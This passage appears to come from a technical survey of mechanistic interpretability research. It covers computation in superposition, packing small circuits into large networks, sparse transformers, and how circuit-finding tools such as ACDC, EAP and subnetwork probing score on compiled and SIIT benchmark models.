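The hand-designed network is the closest thing so far to a compiled model that computes in superposition. Its weights come from a formula, and it does almost as well as the trained network. But it has only one layer, and it computes 100 copies of the same simple function. The trained network's outputs are systematically too small, because scaling them down reduces the leakage into inactive outputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the trained network as a test case for interpretability methods, the purpose Braun and his co-authors had in mind.

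### Packing logic gates

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) had already proved that much greater savings are possible in principle. Its main example is "universal AND", in which a network must compute the AND of every pair of $m$ true-or-false features, only a few of which are true at once. One unit can compute one AND, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, using one unit per pair would take 499,500 units.

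In their construction, each unit reads a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are true. To compute whether two particular features are both true, the network averages all the units that read both. If both are true, all these units are active. If only one is true, a unit is active only if its subset contains another true feature, which is rare, so the average stays close to 0.

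The number of units needed grows only with a power of $\log m$, far more slowly than the number of pairs. But the proof guarantees a saving only for very large $m$, because it uses a number of units proportional to $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. For 1,000 features, $(\log m)^8$ alone is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs. Smaller networks may still work in practice.

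If the features arrive in superposition, one layer needs about $\sqrt m$ units, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Several layers need more, because errors grow from one layer to the next. Hänni et al. therefore insert extra layers that clean up the errors. A network of width $d$ can then run a sparse logic circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$. Adler and Shavit prove nearly matching lower bounds in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), and find an exponential gap between how many features a network can store and how many it can compute with.

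### Packing whole networks

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from logic gates to arbitrary small networks. They take $T$ small networks that perform unrelated tasks, of which any input needs at most $k$, and combine them as follows:

1. Give each small network its own random directions in the large residual stream. The directions of different networks overlap slightly.
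2. Assign each neuron of a small network to several neurons of the large one. Each large neuron serves many small networks.
3. Average over these copies to recover the small neuron's value, then apply the small network's output weights and write the result to its directions in the stream.

If each small network has $n$ parameters, the large one needs about $kTn$, up to logarithmic factors. This is at least as many as the small networks have in total, so the method saves neurons but not parameters. Placing the small networks side by side would take many more neurons, and nearly all possible connections between neurons would have a weight of zero, as in a compiled model. Packing uses those connections, so it could make compiled weights look more natural.

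In August 2025, Bushnaq and Mendel added a note that some of the mathematics was wrong. With their original construction, errors grow too much over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected version for networks made only of MLP layers. If the large network has $D$ neurons per layer, each small circuit has $d$, and at most $z$ circuits are active at once, the number that fit is roughly

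$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2},$$

again up to logarithmic factors. For $D$ = 1,000, $d$ = 10 and $z$ = 2, this is 2,500 circuits, compared with 100 if each circuit had its own neurons. The main conclusion of the original survives, which is that the number of circuits grows with the number of parameters rather than the number of neurons.

The correction matters because the largest errors don't appear until the second layer. Active circuits leak into inactive ones, and in the next layer the weights of the inactive circuits carry this leakage back into the active ones. The corrected construction limits this error by letting each circuit use only a small fraction of the neurons. A one-layer network doesn't have this problem, so it may not need sparse connections. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a one-layer network trained on universal AND. In preliminary experiments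 described in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, one-layer networks also learned dense connections, but they learned sparse ones when the inputs included noise like that of a deeper network. Noise can't be the only cause of sparse connections, though, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's one-layer network developed sparse codewords without it.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected theory with hand-written weights for many small circuits that rotate two-dimensional inputs. According to a comment under the post, the theory works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004. In the example with $D$ = 1,000 and $d$ = 10, that allows fewer than 40 circuits, while 100 would fit side by side. At this threshold, packing saves space only if the large network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. The comment adds that networks small enough for a laptop leave little room for superposition.

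### Has anyone packed compiled programs?

Nobody appears to have packed RASP programs into one network in this way. Sah, and separately Vergara-Browne and Soto, put known algorithms into language models by other means.

Tracr's models would need changes first, because they don't meet the assumptions of the corrected construction:

- **Only MLPs:** The construction has no attention heads, and `frac_prevs` needs one to average over positions.
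- **Silence when inactive:** All neurons of an inactive circuit must be at zero. A compiled program has no off switch. Its constant feature and its position code are nonzero at every token, so its layers keep computing whether or not anyone needs the answer.
- **Tolerance of noise:** Small errors in an inactive circuit must not affect its next layer. Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100, so an interference of just 0.05 in one score would change that position's weight relative to the others by a factor of about 150.

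Lack of sparsity is also a problem, as Bereska and colleagues suspected when their compressed Tracr models showed no superposition. A single program uses most of its features on every input. A large collection of programs, with only one or two used on each input, would be much sparser and so a better candidate for superposition.

### Starting from a learned sparse model

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took the opposite approach and trained transformers that have little room for superposition. They trained the models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models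 with the same loss.

One of the circuits, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, is close to `frac_prevs`. A head attends about equally to all the tokens so far and averages a mark for opening brackets, just as `frac_prevs` averages a mark for "x". A second head then checks whether the average is above a threshold. This explains a mistake the model makes on long lists. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100, and the model then closes only one bracket. Dense models of similar ability can make the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar mechanism.

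Gao and his co-authors then tried to link sparse models to dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, together with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other before every attention layer and MLP. During training, they also ran hybrids that switched from one model to the other partway through, and penalised the hybrids if their predictions differed from the dense model's. They then changed a single channel that recorded the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change made the dense model more likely to predict a colon instead of a new line, but the effect was weaker.

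These two examples show that the bridges can carry some meaningful changes, but not that the dense model runs the sparse model's whole circuit. Gao and his co-authors call the results preliminary. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and some of their components still have several roles.

### Distilling a sparse MLP into a dense one

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their main model, trained on simple children's stories, has five layers with 8,192 neurons in each MLP. At each token, only the eight most active neurons in each MLP affect the output. This makes the neurons much easier to interpret. When a language model used a description of a neuron to predict whether the neuron would be active on a new example, it was right 87%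 of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss.

The researchers then trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the sparse MLP in the middle layer. This is a realistic amount of compression, because a normally trained dense model needs that many neurons per MLP to match the sparse model's loss. The dense MLP's normalised squared error was 7.8%. It comes close to the sparse MLP's outputs with an eighth as many neurons, so it must use the same neurons for several of the sparse MLP's computations.

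To see how, Korznikov and his co-authors measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron was active. For each sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the response. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron had four unrelated roles, including predicting body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon". Sparse neurons that were often active together also tended to use the same dense neurons.

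The figure of 150 adds little independent evidence, because if each of the 8,192 sparse neurons uses 20 of the 1,024 dense ones, the average dense neuron must be used by 160 sparse ones. The measure also can't fully separate cause from coincidence. Eight sparse neurons are active at once, so a dense neuron that responds to one of them will seem to respond to the others too. As a separate check, Korznikov and his co-authors averaged the weights of the sparse neurons that each dense neuron seemed to combine, and compared the result with the dense neuron's actual weights. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled version, so the dense neurons are partly mixtures of the sparse ones.

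In both projects, the sparse model is trained, so nobody knows its algorithm in advance. Korznikov and his co-authors know exactly which sparse neurons are active, but have to work out what they mean from examples. Gao and his co-authors spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. A mistake in interpreting the sparse model would carry over to any dense model whose ground truth came from it.

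Distilling a compiled MLP would avoid this step, though nobody appears to have tried it. Some of Tracr's MLPs already resemble the sparse ones. A lookup table for two variables with 30 values each has 900 neurons, one for each combination of values, and only one combination occurs at a time. A narrower dense MLP trained to reproduce the table would have to share neurons between combinations, but the compiler's labels would still describe what the whole MLP computes. `frac_prevs` would be a poor choice here because its only working MLP just checks whether a token is "x".

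## Do interpretability tools perform differently on the more realistic models?

On most tasks, the circuit-finding method ACDC does at least as well on the compiled model as on the SIIT model. This is the most direct evidence on whether added realism changes a tool's score. Gupta and colleagues also used ACDC to compare SIIT models with natural ones. Researchers have usually published scores for other tools on only one kind of model, so we don't know whether added realism would change the ranking of the tools.

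### How the tools find a circuit

All of these tools search a network's possible connections for the ones that make up the circuit. ACDC tests the connections one at a time and removes those with little effect on the output, so later tests run on an already reduced network.

Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn a mask, a set of numbers that determine which nodes to keep. The loss is lower when the masked network does the task better and when it keeps fewer nodes. An edge-level version learns a number for each connection rather than for each node.

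Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once. Let $m$ be what a connection contributes on the original input and $m'$ what it contributes on another input. EAP's score for the connection is

$$(m' - m)^\top \nabla L,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss at the input of the receiving component. This takes only a few passes through the network, but it assumes that the loss changes in a straight line between the two values.

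EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Suppose the output is $\min(1, 2a)$, where $a$ is a component's activation, and the swap changes $a$ from 1 to 0, so the output also falls from 1 to 0. The slope at $a = 1$ is zero, so EAP estimates that the swap has no effect. If EAP-IG uses ten evenly spaced points, the slope is 2 at five of them and 0 at the other five. The average slope is 1, so EAP-IG correctly estimates that the output falls by 1.

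### What edge AUROC measures

Gupta and colleagues score these methods by edge AUROC. They make each method stricter in steps and record the shares of true and false connections it keeps at each step. Edge AUROC is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the probability that the method ranks a random true connection above a random false one.

A method can have a high AUROC and still return the wrong circuit. The SIIT model for `frac_prevs` has two layers with four heads each, which gives 54 possible connections if each head counts as one node. Four of them belong to the circuit. If a method ranks five false connections first and the four true ones next, its top four connections are all false, but its AUROC is 0.9 because each true connection ranks above 45 of the 50 false ones.

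The score also slightly disadvantages node-level SP, because Gupta and colleagues count a connection as found whenever SP keeps the nodes at both ends. Even if SP kept exactly the right nodes for `frac_prevs`, this rule would add two false connections, from the embedding to the output and from the first MLP to the output, and lower its AUROC from 1 to about 0.98.

### ACDC on compiled and SIIT models

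Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on the Tracr and SIIT models. In all but five cases, its edge AUROC was higher on the Tracr model or the same on both. They conclude that circuits in SIIT models seem harder to find.

This result is expected. In the compiled `frac_prevs`, the two idle layers output exactly zero. Replacing their output with that from another input therefore changes nothing, and ACDC can discard them easily. In the SIIT model, one non-aligned node changes the answer in 9% of swaps, so ACDC has to distinguish small effects from large ones. The number of heads may also matter, since the released SIIT models usually have more heads than the compiled ones and therefore more false connections to rule out.

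Gupta and colleagues don't report the same comparison for SP or EAP. EAP might do badly on compiled models too, because Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100, which can make the gradient a poor guide to what a full swap would do. If three tokens share a head's attention equally, the slope of one token's weight with respect to its score before scaling is 100 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 22, but the weight can rise by at most 2/3. If one token gets all the attention, the slope is practically zero, even though a full swap could move the attention to another token.

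### Which method did best in 2024?

On the 16 main SIIT models, ACDC outperformed every other method except EAP-IG, from which it was statistically indistinguishable. The effect size in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
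| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Node-level SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge-level SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The difference between ACDC and edge-level SP is statistically significant but tiny, which looks odd. Gupta and colleagues report using the Mann-Whitney U-test, which doesn't pair scores from the same task. With 16 scores per method, an effect size of 0.541 would give a p-value of about 0.7 in that test. The published p-values fit better with a paired test, which compares two methods task by task. The lowest p-value across all their comparisons, 0.000031, is the smallest that a signed-rank test can give with 16 tasks. If they did use a paired test, ACDC probably beats edge-level SP on most tasks, but by a small margin.

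Gupta and colleagues also write that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a p-value of 0.099 doesn't establish that, since 16 tasks may be too few to detect a modest difference. ACDC did worse than every method except EAP on the model that checks whether a word's length is odd or even, and nobody has explained why.

The clear gap between ACDC and node-level SP was new. ACDC's developers had compared the two in 2023 on a few tasks, including some compiled models, and found them about equally good. The more realistic models might explain the change, but so might the larger number of tasks. For most of the earlier tasks, the reference circuits were also ones that researchers had found by hand, which may be incomplete.

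### Are gradient-based methods at a disadvantage?

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the small gradients of SIIT models may be why SP and EAP did worse than ACDC. But small gradients alone can't explain EAP's low scores, because AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the connections. If every gradient were a thousand times smaller, every EAP score would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking changes only if some gradients shrink more than others, as in the $\min(1, 2a)$ example, where an important component has a slope of zero. EAP-IG also uses gradients and did about as well as ACDC, which suggests that EAP's problem is measuring the slope at a single point.

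The concern is more plausible for SP. Its loss balances task performance against a penalty for keeping nodes, and the penalty can dominate if the task gradients are tiny. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by trying penalties of different strengths. To settle the question, researchers could score the methods on earlier training checkpoints of the SIIT models, from before their outputs became so confident.

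*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later reran both versions of EAP on the 16 main models and the IOI model, and found a smaller gap between them. On average, turning a method's circuit into the true one required adding or removing 3.61 connections for EAP and 2.98 for EAP-IG. Between 70% and 80% of the errors were missed connections. On `frac_prevs`, both methods got one connection wrong.

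Yin and colleagues' own method, CircuitLasso, uses neither gradients nor interventions. It records the network's activations on many inputs and predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components, with a penalty that sets weak connections to zero. It averaged 3.16 errors and took a third as long as EAP-IG. It made the same number of errors as EAP-IG on 11 of the 16 main models.

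### What changed in the 2026 reruns

Tan and colleagues reran all five 2024 methods as baselines for a new method that learns from known circuits. Such a method could do well too easily if the same circuit appeared in both its training and test data, so they grouped models whose programs differed only in names and constants, whose programs provably behaved identically, or whose circuits matched.

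This is how they found the 48 duplicates among the 84 InterpBench models built from RASP programs. They excluded these, the defective model and two others too closely related to test models, then added the eight usable models they had trained themselves. They used 25 of the resulting 41 models for training and 16 for testing.

An average of a tool's scores over the whole benchmark needs to account for the duplicates, since 56 of the 84 models share just eight circuits. The 2024 comparison may have a milder version of this problem. Seven of its 16 models apply a fixed rule to each token, which takes only one MLP, so they probably have very similar circuits.

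The table shows how the 2024 methods performed on the 16 test models. The last two columns give medians for circuits with no more connections than the true circuit.

| Method | Median AUROC | Mean AUROC | Share of chosen connections that are right | Share of the true circuit found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.956 | 71% | 56% |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.949 | 58% | 58% |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.896 | 60% | 59% |
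| Edge-level SP | 0.855 | 0.847 | 50% | 47% |
| Node-level SP | 0.848 | 0.819 | 50% | 36% |

ACDC and EAP-IG again perform best, but EAP does much better than in the 2024 results. Its median is close to theirs but its mean is well below theirs, so it seems to work on most of these models and fail badly on a few. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because Tan and colleagues used a different selection of models. Still, it no longer seems right to say that EAP generally does badly on SIIT models.

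The last two columns show that a method can have a high AUROC and still put many false connections at the top of its ranking. This can happen because the true circuit typically contains only 5.7% of a model's connections. When methods may return only as many connections as the circuit contains, even the best typically find less than 60% of it.

The AUROC figures above use every possible cut-off. Tan and colleagues' main evaluation instead compares circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. EAP-IG has the highest median in that evaluation. These sizes are coarse for such small networks. In a two-layer model with 110 connections (counting a head's queries, keys and values separately), four of the ten allow at most one connection.

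### Finding the circuit or preserving the behaviour

On natural models, researchers often judge a method by how well the circuit it finds preserves the model's behaviour. Tan and colleagues also calculated this, averaging over the ten sizes. ACDC scored 0.956, edge-level SP 0.952 and EAP 0.831. Edge-level SP is almost as good as ACDC and much better than EAP on this measure, but its AUROC over all cut-offs is far below theirs.

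Scoring methods by behaviour instead of against known circuits can change their ranking, even on the same models. SP's loss rewards preserving behaviour, which a method can do with connections outside the known circuit. Some of the disagreement may also come from the circuit labels, because most InterpBench circuits can't fully reproduce their model's behaviour on their own.

### Learning to recognise circuits

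Tan and colleagues' new method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), treats each transformer as a graph and trains a second network to identify which connections belong to the circuit. For each connection, this network receives activations from two inputs, the gradient at the receiving component, and what the connection passes on. It then passes information between neighbouring connections and scores each one. After training on the 25 labelled models, it can score a new model's connections without further training.

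In the main evaluation, GCL had a median AUROC of 0.946 on the 16 test models, compared with 0.926 without the exchange of information between connections. Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks. It needs no labelled circuits, and its median was 0.950. With every cut-off included, the medians were 0.945 for GCL and 0.887 for PGExplainer, both below EAP's 0.960.

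These scores show that GCL generalises to new SIIT models, but it might not generalise to natural ones. The strictness loss pushes non-aligned nodes to have the same effect on the output whatever the input. GCL could learn to detect this trace of SIIT, which natural models lack. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with known circuits and leave larger, normally trained ones to future work.

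### From SIIT models to a language model

The ranking did change in a small study that tested the same tools on SIIT models and on a normally trained language model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* has an AI agent explain what each component of a given circuit does. The agent observes a component's activations, forms a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. For `frac_prevs`, one agent guessed that the first MLP detects "x". It planned to swap the MLP's activations between "x" and other tokens and check whether the fractions changed as if the tokens themselves had been swapped.

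The researchers compared agents based on different language models. On the 84 SIIT models, two AI judges scored how well each agent described the components and whether it identified the overall task. The researchers then gave three of the agents ten components to describe from a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and human raters judged the descriptions.

| Agent's model | SIIT: component descriptions (0 to 1) | SIIT: tasks identified | Llama-3-8B: correct descriptions |
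| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |

Gemini did best on the SIIT models and worst on Llama. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because the component's output was correlated with the answer. The Llama circuit contains components that look important but have little effect when intervened on, as well as heads that can compensate for each other. SIIT models contain fewer such components, since the strictness loss trains components outside the circuit not to affect the answer, and the benchmark covers only components in the circuit. One circuit with ten components is too little to rank the agents, but it shows that a good score on SIIT models may not carry over to a language model.

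### Reading a program directly from the weights

A tool that reads only a model's weights should be especially sensitive to how realistic those weights are. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a decompiler that takes the weight matrices of a Tracr-compiled transformer and writes the RASP program piece by piece. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled each one with Tracr, and adapted the decompiler's design from the speech-recognition model Whisper.

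They tested it on 1,000 new programs. When they gave it the correct beginning of the program at each step, it reproduced just over 30% of the programs exactly. When it had to build on its own earlier output, this fell to 26%, but 73% of its programs did the same thing as the original. For example, it might write "the absolute value of x" where the original had "x if positive, otherwise 0". These are the same if x is a count, which can't be negative.

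The 73% may partly reflect how similar the random programs are. In a sample of 10,000 from the training data, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, so the decompiler can sometimes succeed by recognising a common function. The decompiler is also about a thousand times as large as the transformers it decompiles.

Nobody appears to have tested this decompiler on compressed or SIIT models, though Thurnherr and Riesen suggest compressed Tracr models as a next step. The existing decompiler would probably fail on them because it was trained on weights in Tracr's standard layout. Even a simple rotation of the residual stream changes most of the weights it takes as input, while leaving the program the same.

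Retraining the decompiler on more realistic models would take a lot of compute. Training 533,000 SIIT models would take a single graphics card about 61 years, even at one hour each, the short end of the usual range for the main InterpBench models. Rotated copies of compiled models would take almost no compute to make, so they would be a practical first test of whether a decompiler can learn to ignore the layout of the weights. But success on them wouldn't show that it can decompile weights produced by training.
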